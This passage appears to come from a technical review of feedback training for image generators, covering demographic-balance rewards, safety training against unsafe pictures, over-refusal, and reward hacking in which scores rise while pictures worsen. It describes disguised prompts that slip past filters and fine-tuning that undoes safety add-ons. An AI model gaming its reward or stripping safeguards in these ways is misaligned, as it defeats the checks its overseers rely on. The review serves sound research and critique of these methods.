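The two studies also disagree about HPS and race. Abdel Magid's team found that it ranked White people highest, while Cai's team found that HPSv2.0 scored White people slightly below average and Middle Eastern people slightly above. Different versions of HPS could explain this, or different kinds of picture, since a preference measured on one set of pictures may not hold for another. One study used existing sets of matched pictures, including plain portraits, and the other used scenes that FLUX generated.

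Cai and colleagues then tried to use such a preference deliberately. They trained one reward model on 2.94 million pairs in which the woman always won and another on pairs in which the man always won. The first reduced the share of men in the videos from 90% to 65%, and the second raised it to 98%. The team chose not to train a neutral reward model because it would not correct the generator's initial skew. In the formula for ideal feedback training, equal rewards likewise leave the original shares unchanged.

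However, a fixed preference for women strong enough to balance a prompt that initially produces 90% men would skew a prompt that is already balanced. Fair-GRPO avoids this because its reward falls to zero as the groups become equal.

### The disagreement over the target

All these methods require someone to decide what the right mixture is. Fair-GRPO and mDPO aim for equal shares, which can produce odd results for age and race. HoloFair's age bands are under 30, 30 to 59, and 60 or over, so a perfect score for "a professional person" requires a third of the people to be at least 60. Its race categories combine Middle Eastern and Latino people because people and classifiers often disagreed about them. The combined group's target is one fifth, but if the two groups were separate, each would have a target of one sixth.

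Cai and colleagues also measure bias as distance from equal shares, but they use it as a diagnostic. They accept that real proportions may legitimately differ between activities and places. They argue that a prompt about "a person" gives no reason for a skew, so any skew reveals what the generator has learned. This argument more easily justifies using equal shares as a baseline for measurement than as a goal for training.

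A developer who prefers real-world shares can still use Fair-GRPO. For a target share p_k, the reward becomes

r = log( N · p_k / N_k )

Suppose the target is 20% women, or four out of 20 pictures, and the generator draws only two women. Each picture of a woman scores log(4/2), or +0.69, and each picture of a man scores log(16/18), or −0.12. The developer would need a separate target for every occupation. The HoloFair paper gives the formula without testing it.

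The choice of target also changes what counts as a fault in a judge. Abdel Magid's team treats the link between scores and American employment figures as evidence that the judges reward more than quality. Someone who wants pictures to reflect the workforce might welcome that link, but would still object to judges that score men higher in occupations where most workers are women. Turning most non-White people White is wrong by either standard.

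The third possible target is whatever suits the user's request. Abdel Magid's team relies on this idea when it argues that someone who improves an existing picture expects the person in it to keep the same identity. A request for a new picture may determine who should appear, as with "a German soldier in 1943", or leave it open, as with "a doctor". Google's Gemini showed that a correction designed for open prompts can produce wrong images for prompts that specify identity. The HoloFair team checked for side effects with five general prompts, including ones for a café and some vegetables, but none specified a person's identity, so the results can't show whether Fair-GRPO would repeat Gemini's mistake.

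## Training experiments on unsafe images

Filters on prompts and finished pictures leave the generator unchanged, so anyone who runs an open model can remove them. Concept removal changes the generator or its guidance so that it no longer draws what a given word stands for. This method needs only a list of words, but words alone are a poor guide to whether a picture is harmful. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a knife, which is harmless in a picture of a kitchen but not in a scene of harassment. Feedback training compares or scores whole pictures, so it can in principle take context into account.

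When a user asks for a forbidden picture, safety feedback aims to make the generator depart from the prompt, which would normally count as a prompt error.

### Pairs of harmful and harmless pictures

AlignGuard, which the team first released as SafetyDPO, creates its preference pairs without human labels:

1. A language model takes 723 harmful concepts in seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity) and writes prompts for scenes that contain them.
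2. It rewrites each prompt to remove the harmful content.
3. The generator draws one picture for the harmful prompt and one for the rewritten prompt.
4. The program marks the picture from the rewritten prompt as better.

Training uses DPO on about 15,700 pairs, and each pair appears in the loss twice:

L = L_DPO(harmless over harmful picture, given the harmful prompt) + L_DPO(harmless over harmful picture, given the harmless prompt)

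The term with the harmful prompt teaches the generator to draw the harmless scene instead. On its own, it would reward ignoring the prompt, so the other term rewards following a harmless prompt. Without that other term, classifiers flagged 16% of the pictures generated from harmful test prompts, compared with 7% for the full method. When the preferred picture was plain black, much like a refusal, they flagged 21%.

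### One add-on for each kind of harm

AlignGuard doesn't retrain the whole generator. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small correction to each large table of parameters W:

W_new = W + B · A

B and A are thin tables. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a correction of rank 4 has 8,000 numbers instead of a million. Liu and colleagues trained a separate add-on for each of the seven categories, then merged them:

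1. The program runs 100 harmful prompts through the generator with each add-on in turn.
2. For each unit of the add-on, it records which of the seven versions responds most strongly to each prompt.
3. The merged add-on takes each unit from the version that responded most strongly most often.

The merged add-on left 7% of pictures flagged. A single add-on trained on all the categories left about 20%, based on its results for each category, although the paper gives an average of 16%. The team attributes the difference to different parts of the network handling different kinds of harm. The evidence is mixed, because the add-on for hate reduced flagged pictures in the sexual category to 11%, while the add-on for sexual content reduced them only to 16%.

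The table compares AlignGuard with three other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. SLD steers generation away from unsafe concepts, while ESD-u and UCE change the model's parameters to remove them. The first three numeric columns show the share of images that the classifiers Q16 and NudeNet flagged. The team didn't train on I2P or on Unsafe Diffusion, another set of human-written prompts.

| Method | Team's test prompts | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | CLIP similarity, harmless captions |
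|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 36% | 52% | 33.5 |
| SLD | 27% | 19% | 30% | 32.2 |
| ESD-u | 22% | 25% | 21% | 29.6 |
| UCE | 33% | 30% | 38% | 32.0 |
| AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% | 32.3 |

AlignGuard had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on thousands of prompts and pictures, while the other methods received only the names of the seven categories. The team gave them only these names because, when it gave UCE all 723 concepts, the pictures for harmless captions bore almost no relation to the captions. CLIP similarity on those captions fell to 3.1, though only 2% of UCE's pictures were unsafe.

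AlignGuard also produced fewer unsafe pictures from prompts that people had disguised to look harmless. Across four kinds of disguise, classifiers flagged 43% to 67% of the original generator's pictures, 21% to 43% of ESD-u's and 7% to 12% of AlignGuard's.

One result suggests that the exact percentages are unreliable. The share of pictures flagged was 10% with a tenth of the training data, 17% with half, and 7% with all of it. The paper concludes that more data helps, but the uneven pattern could also mean that results vary considerably between training runs.

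### Different limits for different users

Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that a single safety limit can't suit an artist, a trauma researcher and a parent. They invented 1,000 users, each with an age, gender, religion and state of health, and had GPT-4.1-mini infer which of seven content categories each user would ban. For a harmful prompt, the preferred picture is the harmless one if the user bans the prompt's category and the harmful one if the user allows it.

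A language model encodes the user's profile as a list of numbers. Extra attention layers pass these numbers to the frozen generator alongside the prompt, making generation about 6% slower. The team tested five profiles. The most permissive user bans only non-consensual content, and the strictest, a five-year-old girl, bans all seven categories.

The researchers also introduced a stricter classifier, which asked Qwen3-VL whether a picture contained any of ten kinds of harm, including propaganda and political misinformation. On pictures from their own dataset, Sage, the new classifier's F1 score against human labels was 0.89, compared with 0.61 for Q16 and NudeNet together. The table shows the share of pictures that each classifier flagged.

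| Generator | Training | I2P, Q16 and NudeNet | Sage, Q16 and NudeNet | Sage, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 38.0% | 50.5% | 78.5% |
| | SafetyDPO | 32.6% | 43.0% | 42.1% |
| | Personalised, most permissive | 17.5% | 25.6% | 29.5% |
| | Personalised, strictest | 11.9% | 20.3% | 24.2% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | None | 31.2% | 58.0% | 84.2% |
| | SafetyDPO | 29.6% | 46.5% | 48.5% |
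| | Personalised, most permissive | 18.3% | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| | Personalised, strictest | 5.1% | 9.6% | 12.4% |

Qwen3-VL flagged far more of the untrained generators' pictures than the older classifiers did, but about as many of the pictures made after SafetyDPO training. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SafetyDPO therefore seems to remove 46% of the unsafe pictures when Qwen3-VL is used to flag them, but only 15% when the older classifiers are used.

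SafetyDPO did much worse here than in its developers' tests, where it reduced the flagged share on I2P from 36% to 11%. Lei's team retrained it on Sage, whose pictures came from a different generator, FLUX.1-dev, so this isn't a failed replication. The team also found that ESD-u had no benefit on Sage, although it had more than halved the flagged share in AlignGuard's comparison. Results for a rival method evidently depend heavily on how a team trains it.

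With the permissive profile, Stable Diffusion XL's score on a reward model for human preference rose from 0.284 to 0.302. The paper attributes this gain to relaxing over-cautious limits, but the original generator had none of these limits and scored lower. A more likely cause is that the adapter learned from FLUX's more attractive pictures. With the strictest profile, an aesthetic score fell from 5.90 to 5.51.

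The training protected less well against harmful concepts it had not covered. On 21 such concepts, Qwen3-VL flagged 35.2% of the trained model's pictures under the strictest profile, compared with 85.5% of those from the original Stable Diffusion XL.

### Rewarding a safer version of the prompt

AlignGuard and the personalised method both learn from pictures prepared in advance. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, had Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw new pictures throughout training and trained it on them with GRPO. The reward comes from the encoders of the reward model HPSv2:

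1. The program encodes a set of safe descriptions and a set of unsafe ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the safety direction v.
2. It encodes the prompt as z. If z · v is negative, the program treats the prompt as unsafe and replaces z with z′ = (z + 0.5v) / ‖z + 0.5v‖.
3. The reward is the inner product of the picture's encoding with z′, or with z if the prompt is safe.

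Suppose each encoding has only two numbers, v is (1, 0) and an unsafe prompt is (−0.6, 0.8). A picture that matches the prompt exactly would normally score 1.00, and a safer picture at (0, 1) would score 0.80. With the adjusted prompt, which is about (−0.12, 0.99), the matching picture scores 0.87 and the safer one scores 0.99. The generator now gets a higher reward for the safer picture, which still shares much of its content with the request.

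Training used about 1,900 prompts for nudity and 7,100 harmless ones similar to GenEval's, and needed no prepared pictures. On the 4,703 prompts of I2P, the share of pictures that Q16 flagged fell from 48.9% to 18.1%. The share of violent pictures fell from 46% to 17%, even though the unsafe prompts in training were mostly about nudity. NudeNet's count of exposed body parts fell from 646 to 31, of which 27 were feet, bellies or armpits.

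The paper's abstract reports the 18.1% alongside a count of only 15 body parts, but the two results come from different versions of the generator. The version with the count of 15 learned from unsafe descriptions with no safe ones as targets, and Q16 flagged 33.4% of its pictures.

The effect on harmless prompts was mixed. GenEval accuracy rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, or to 44.1% without the GenEval-like training prompts, but the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, where lower is better) worsened from 37 to 52. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on generated pictures and consider FID a poor measure of visual quality. FID worsened more, from 91 to 167, in a separate test with a cruder reward that only penalised similarity to unsafe prompts and no harmless prompts in training.

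### A controller for a frozen generator

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, left the generator alone and trained a small controller to correct unfinished pictures. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the controller acts at every fifth of the 50 denoising steps. It receives a summary of the unfinished picture and an estimate of how unsafe the result will be, then chooses a strength a between 0 and 1. The corrected noise estimate is

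ε_new = ε − κ · a · d

where κ is a fixed scale and d is the part of the direction towards unsafe content that the prompt is also pushing in. At a = 0, nothing changes. The controller earns a reward when the estimated risk falls and pays a cost for strong corrections and for moving far from the original picture. The finished picture earns a further reward for looking good, fitting the prompt and being safe.

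The researchers tested the controller on 647 prompts from I2P and on disguised versions of them. SAFREE is an earlier method that needs no training.

| Generator | Prompts | Original | SAFREE | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Direct | 41% | 21% | 21% |
| | Disguised | 49% | 20% | 17% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Direct | 42% | 20% | 19% |
| | Disguised | 47% | 22% | 20% |
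| Stable Diffusion 3 | Direct | 44% | 23% | 23% |
| | Disguised | 52% | 23% | 19% |

On direct prompts, the trained controller was hardly safer than SAFREE. (For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the paper's results by category average 19%, so the 21% may be a mistake.) It was slightly safer on disguised prompts and damaged picture quality less. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID rose from 14.4 to 15.8 with the controller and to 17.1 with SAFREE. When the controller was trained without the reward for the finished picture, FID rose to 18.4.

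Like the prompt rewriter that Jeon's team trained, the controller protects users only while it is running, so it suits a company that hosts its own generator better than one that publishes the generator's parameters.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means blocking or changing pictures that the policy allows. These generators don't return a refusal message, so the user gets a different picture from the one requested.

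The personalised experiment offers some evidence of over-refusal. Its most permissive user bans only non-consensual content, so most of the requested pictures should have changed little. Yet the share of flagged images fell by half on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by a third on Stable Diffusion XL. The training probably removed much content that this user had allowed.

Lei and colleagues also measured a pass rate. A picture passes if it leaves out everything the user bans and still shows what the user allows. On Stable Diffusion XL, 68% of pictures passed with their method, 57% with SafetyDPO when GPT-4 first rewrote the prompt to suit the user, and 19% with the original generator. The rate doesn't separate pictures that failed for being too explicit from those that failed for being too cautious.

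AlignGuard's test on harmless prompts uses captions of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. After safety training, a generator could draw these scenes as well as before but fail on anatomy for a medical course or a battle for a history book, and the test wouldn't detect it.

The training labels can also cause over-refusal. AlignGuard's harmful prompts include "Angry workers fighting police on the street", which a newspaper might reasonably want to illustrate. Lei's team lists harlequin ichthyosis, a rare skin disease, among the shocking concepts in its tests. If a generator avoids such subjects, the avoidance counts as a success in a test that uses the same labels.

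### Classifiers used for both training and testing

The risk of fitting the model to the classifier is clearest in Han and Lee's work, which used NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service for both the training signal and the main test. They also tested with Q16, which they had not used in training, and it flagged 28% to 35% of pictures when attackers interfered with generation itself.

SafeDiffusion-R1 has a milder form of the problem, since its reward model and Q16 both build on CLIP. The drop in NudeNet detections is more independent evidence. AlignGuard was trained without a safety classifier, so the generator had no direct way to adapt to one. In the personalised experiment, GPT-4.1-mini inferred the users' limits, wrote the prompts and judged the images for the pass rate, although its pass verdicts matched those of human experts in 84% of 120 cases.

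Qwen3-VL, an independent classifier, also makes mistakes. It flagged 12.5% of images generated from COCO's everyday captions, about the same as the 12.4% it still flagged under the strictest profile on Stable Diffusion XL. Many of the latter may therefore be false alarms.

### When later training brings unsafe content back

People often fine-tune an open generator on a small collection of pictures to teach it a style. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, found that this can undo safety training even when the new pictures are harmless. They applied two concept-removal methods, ESD and SDD, to Stable Diffusion 1.4 as LoRA add-ons. They then fine-tuned the generator on three sets of cartoon pictures, which they had checked for exposed bodies. The table gives the share of generated pictures with exposed body parts, and the figures after fine-tuning are averages over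 the three sets.

| Removal method | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 4.5% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| SDD | 3.7% | 29.1% | 1.8% |

Without any concept removal, the share was 56.5% before fine-tuning and 50.8% after, so fine-tuning restored only part of the original behaviour. Nudity returned early, before the generator had learned the cartoon style. The researchers conclude that the style add-on partly learns to cancel the safety add-on.

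Their remedy, Modular LoRA, keeps the two apart. The developer detaches the safety add-on, trains the style add-on on the original generator, and then attaches both:

W_final = W_original + ΔW_safety + ΔW_style

The remedy was less complete for other harmful content. With ESD, the share of pictures that Q16 flagged rose from 41.4% to 66.6% without the remedy and to 48.7% with it.

Kim and colleagues did not test generators with safety training based on preference pairs or rewards. AlignGuard also works through a small add-on, so it may have the same weakness, but only a direct test could confirm this. FLUX.1-dev did produce more explicit pictures after Kim and colleagues fine-tuned it on Pokémon pictures, but its developer has not published details of its safety training.

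The remedy also conflicts with advice from Liu and colleagues, who recommend merging the safety add-on into the parameters before release so that it is hard to remove. People who fine-tune the merged generator then have no original version to train a style on separately. If the developer publishes the safety add-on as a separate file, careful users can protect it during fine-tuning, but others can leave it out. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can avoid this dilemma by keeping both parts on its own servers.

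## Experiments in which the score rises and the images get worse

Training can raise a judge's score while the pictures get worse by other measures, an effect known as over-optimisation or reward hacking. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict definition, under which a reward is hackable if a generator that maximises it does worse on the true goal than the reference model. Nobody can measure the true goal directly, so researchers compare the reward with other scores, inspect the pictures or ask people.

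### Four rewards, one weakness

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a model that can both read and generate images, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning with four different rewards:

- HPS, the reward model for human preference
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the things named in the prompt
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
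- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and the team tracked eight scores. On the smaller model, training with HPS raised HPS and an aesthetic score but lowered the scores for drawing the right objects. The scores in this run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training with Grounding DINO or ORM raised the score used as the reward but lowered HPS and the aesthetic score. PickScore and VQAScore did not rise consistently under any reward. The combined reward gave steadier but more moderate gains.

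HPS led to images with garish colours, and the other two single rewards led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. Drawing errors, such as bent tennis rackets and duplicated limbs, appeared under all four rewards.

These results are only weak evidence that training with the rewards increased malformed drawing, though the rewards did fail to reduce it. The team did not count malformed pictures before and after training. On EvalAlign, a benchmark that uses a vision-language model to rate how true to life a picture is, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.764 before this training, and its four trained versions scored between 0.756 and 0.784.

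### Telling sound pictures from malformed ones

To find out why, Hong's team collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one well-formed and one malformed picture for the same prompt. The table shows which picture each judge scored higher. A tie counts as half a correct answer.

| Judge | Sound picture | Tie | Malformed picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |
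| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

With 202 pairs, HPS's 53% is indistinguishable from guessing. A version of HPS had done far better on MJ-Bench's quality pairs, which were probably easier.

Grounding DINO and ORM instead gave both pictures the same score about 70% of the time, and a tie does not push the generator toward the sound picture. When Grounding DINO's scores differed, it scored the sound picture higher 78% of the time.

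ArtifactReward is the team's own judge. It uses an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and improves only the question that the model receives:

1. The program starts with a simple question about whether the picture contains unrealistic artefacts.
2. It collects labelled pictures for which the model gives the wrong answer.
3. A language model analyses these mistakes and rewrites the question.
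4. The program keeps the versions that make the correct answers most probable, then repeats the process.

One resulting question has the model look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and ignore deliberate artistic styles. The process needed only about 200 labelled pictures. The paper doesn't state that the 202 test pairs were separate from these examples, so the 80% figure may be too high for new pictures.

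### When a flawed reward still helps

The team also tested the trained models on WISE, the world-knowledge benchmark. Consistency with the prompt's meaning makes up 70% of its score, realism 20% and aesthetics 10%.

| Reward | 1 billion | With ArtifactReward | 7 billion | With ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | | 0.469 | |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
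| ORM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |

On the smaller model, training with HPS improved all three parts of the WISE score, including realism, which rose from 0.355 to 0.452. If WISE were the true goal, this would not be reward hacking by the strict definition, despite the garish colours. On the larger model, HPS lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. A weak generator may have so many faults that even a poor reward improves it, while the same reward may damage a better generator. Results from two sizes of one model aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

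Adding ArtifactReward raised the WISE score in every case. For the smaller model trained with HPS, the gain came almost entirely from realism, which rose to 0.576, while aesthetics fell from 0.612 to 0.547. The same model's EvalAlign score rose from 0.757 to 0.930. These results are encouraging because the reward did not come from either benchmark. However, both benchmarks use automated judges, and the team did not ask people to compare the images.

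### Pictures that grow alike

Each picture can look acceptable while the set becomes monotonous. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this preference mode collapse in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. This collapse fits the theory of the reward-tilted distribution, in which a small but consistent difference in reward can displace nearly all the alternatives.

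Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, divided equally between faces, artistic styles, layouts and tones. It uses four measures:

- **Face similarity** is the average cosine similarity between the encodings of every pair of faces. Lower values mean more varied faces.
- **Style coverage** starts by finding the most similar real painting for each generated picture. It then estimates what share of a collection of paintings the generator could eventually match, divided by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings.
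- **Layout variety** is 1 minus the average overlap between the objects' positions in pictures made from the same prompt.
- **Tonal variety** is the sum of the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across the pictures.

Most of the prompts specify a variation, such as Rococo style or black and white. Much of the lost diversity is therefore also prompt error, because the generator doesn't produce the requested variation. The layout measure is flawed because miscounting raises the score. If one picture shows three boats and another shows five, the unmatched boats count as having no overlap.

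The team trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO and with DanceGRPO, a similar method. The table also includes their own method, D²-Align.

| Training | HPS | GenEval | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 66% | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS reward | 0.361 | 52% | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS reward | 0.367 | 52% | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
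| Flow-GRPO, HPS and CLIP rewards | 0.343 | 64% | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| D²-Align, HPS reward | 0.343 | 64% | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with D²-Align's correction | 0.319 | 64% | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

Flow-GRPO with the HPS reward had the highest HPS score and the least diversity on all four measures. When 20 people chose which generator best showed the requested range of tones, they chose Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the untrained FLUX.1-dev and 33.7% for D²-Align.

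### Correcting the direction of the reward

D²-Align starts from the observation that HPS overrates glossy pictures. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowers the score of a glossy picture, which brings it closer to human judgement. Instead of choosing such words by hand, the method learns a list of numbers, b, that shifts the reward model's encoding of the prompt, e:

e₊ = (e + b) / ‖e + b‖, e₋ = (e − b) / ‖e − b‖

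e_new = e₋ + 1.5 · (e₊ − e₋)

The corrected reward is the similarity between the picture's encoding and e_new. The program first freezes the generator and adjusts b for 3,000 steps to maximize the corrected reward of the generator's pictures. It then freezes b and trains the generator on that reward for 20 steps.

Chen and colleagues describe the shift b as a correction for the reward model's bias, but the first stage uses no human judgements. It finds the b that best suits pictures the generator already makes. The method may therefore work partly by rewarding the generator for staying near its original style, much as a KL penalty does.

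D²-Align also trained the generator for far fewer steps than the 300 used for Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, which could explain some of the preserved diversity. Adding the correction to DanceGRPO, with its other settings unchanged, is a fairer test. Diversity and GenEval accuracy recovered, but the gain in HPS shrank by more than four fifths, from 0.051 to 0.009. Part of the original gain, though, had come from pictures people would not rate more highly.

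### How normalisation magnifies small differences

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to the training method. When Flow-GRPO calculates advantages, it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the rewards are nearly equal, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns trivial differences into large advantages, which the paper calls illusory advantages.

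Pref-GRPO replaces each picture's score with its win rate, the share of the other pictures in the group that it beats in direct comparison. It then normalises the win rates in the same way. The table shows three invented groups of four pictures, assuming that the picture with the higher score wins each comparison.

| Scores | Advantages from scores | Win rates | Advantages from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
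| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 0.301, 0.302, 0.303, 0.304 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 0.300, 0.301, 0.302, 0.309 | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, +1.70 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

The first two rows confirm the diagnosis, since a gap of 0.001 has the same effect on training as a gap of 0.1. But win rates don't remove this magnification. When scores are evenly spaced, win rates give exactly the same advantages as the scores themselves. The paper presents the larger spread of win rates within each group as a benefit, but the normalisation cancels that spread too.

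Win rates do limit the influence of an outlier, as the third row shows. Wang's team used eight pictures per prompt. With that number, one extreme score can produce an advantage of up to 2.65, while the highest win rate produces about 1.53 if the comparisons are consistent and have no ties. Such outliers matter if the generator has found a feature that the judge overrates. Comparing similar pictures directly may also rank them more reliably than scoring them separately.

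In the experiments on FLUX.1-dev, image quality collapsed around step 160 of training on HPSv2, while the score kept rising. Training on UnifiedReward made the pictures unnaturally dark. Pref-GRPO avoided both faults. To separate the effect of win rates from that of the new judge, the team also converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates:

| Training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 62.9% |
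| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.3% | 68.1% |
| Pref-GRPO with a pairwise judge | 69.5% | 70.5% |

Converting the scores substantially reduced the darkening, which supports using win rates. Pref-GRPO also scored 5.8 points higher than training on the original scores on UniGenBench, the team's own benchmark of how well images follow prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the benchmark's judge. The conversion accounts for only 0.7 of those points, so most of the improvement in following prompts came from the pairwise judge used in training. Comparing every pair raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step in groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds in groups of 16.

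### What a KL penalty costs

Without a KL penalty, Flow-GRPO's pictures lost quality and diversity. Liu and colleagues found that a suitable penalty let the generator reach the same reward while preserving both, but training took longer. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports that a penalty also improved most of the other reward scores when GenEval was the training reward.

He and colleagues argue that the penalty can cause more serious problems than a delay. As the generator improves, it moves away from the reference model, and the growing penalty can outweigh the reward. The penalty also discourages useful pictures that the reference model would rarely make. In *iADD* (2026), a KL penalty reduced reward hacking, but the paper's own method, which uses no penalty, achieved higher reward at equal diversity and greater diversity at equal reward.

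A penalty does not always lower the final reward. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter generator on several rewards at once. A moderate penalty reduced early reward hacking and improved the final GenEval 2 score without lowering any of the final rewards. The conflicting results probably depend on the penalty's weight and the length of training, and finding a good weight may take several training runs.

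*GRPO-Guard* (2025) offers a related remedy, correcting a fault in Flow-GRPO's clipping that allowed excessively large updates. When the reward was based on lettering, the correction lowered lettering accuracy from 94% to 93% and raised a combined image-quality score from 0.88 to 0.99. That score includes HPSv2 and ImageReward, so it may miss drawing errors.

### Penalising only doubtful pictures

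GARDO applies the KL penalty only where the reward looks unreliable. It ranks the pictures in a batch by the training reward and by two other scores, ImageReward and an aesthetic score. A picture's uncertainty is

U = (share of the batch it beats on the training reward) − (average share it beats on the other two scores)

A picture that beats 95% of the batch for legible lettering, but only 30% for aesthetics and 20% on ImageReward, has an uncertainty of 0.70, which is 0.95 minus the average of the other two scores (0.25). Penalising the most uncertain 10% or so of pictures was enough to prevent reward hacking in the team's tests. The method also gives extra weight to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group.

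In a small test on artificial data, ordinary reinforcement learning failed to raise the reward with a heavy penalty and suffered severe mode collapse with a light one. GARDO reached the maximum reward and found all the high-reward clusters. He et al. report similar benefits for image generators, with no loss of training speed.

GARDO depends on the other scores to detect the fault. In Hong's test, the malformed picture scored higher on ImageReward in 31% of pairs and on an aesthetic measure in 58%, so GARDO may leave many malformed pictures unpenalised. GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the generator. This speeds up learning, but the penalty no longer limits how far the generator can drift from where it started.

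### Combining rewards

Combining rewards helps when they have different weaknesses. In Chen's experiment, adding CLIP to HPS raised Flow-GRPO's style coverage from 0.044 to 0.133, still below the untrained generator's 0.179, and lowered the HPS score by 0.024. Wang and colleagues likewise found that adding CLIP reduced oversaturation without eliminating it. HPS and Grounding DINO both failed to detect most malformed drawing, so combining them could not correct it.

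In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps. Its CLIP score rose by 7.3%, but its HPS score fell by 2.8%. Because an average can hide such a drop, the team counts the share of images that beat the original generator's on every score, which it calls the joint domination rate.

Their method sets a separate target for each prompt, because the highest achievable scores differ between prompts. It generates many pictures for a prompt and keeps the score combinations that no other picture beats overall. Training then moves the generator's scores towards those combinations. People preferred the method's pictures in nearly 80% of comparisons, but only 48% of its pictures beat the baseline on two scores at once, and 17% on four. A generator that people prefer can therefore still improve one quality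 and worsen another in most of its pictures.

### Stopping early or changing the judges

Early stopping ends training before the pictures deteriorate. It needs no new reward model, but it gives up any later improvement, and researchers can't tell from the reward alone when to stop. Wang's team saw a collapse near step 160 and Hong's soon after step 1,200, with different generators and settings, so a fixed number of steps is a poor guide. Liu's team found that a KL penalty, unlike early stopping, suppresses the damage while allowing the reward to keep rising.

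Ba and colleagues use a vision-language model to detect early signs of collapse, based on examples collected for each reward model. When it detects them, the program stops training, drops the responsible reward, and resumes from an earlier version of the generator. Someone has to collect examples of each failure in advance, and the vision-language model may miss new kinds of failure.

ArtifactReward instead adds a judge for a known fault. In Hong's experiments, it improved realism but modestly lowered aesthetic scores. However, the judge stayed fixed during training, so a longer run could teach the generator to exploit the judge's mistakes too. People would have to label new pictures as the generator changes to keep the judge up to date.
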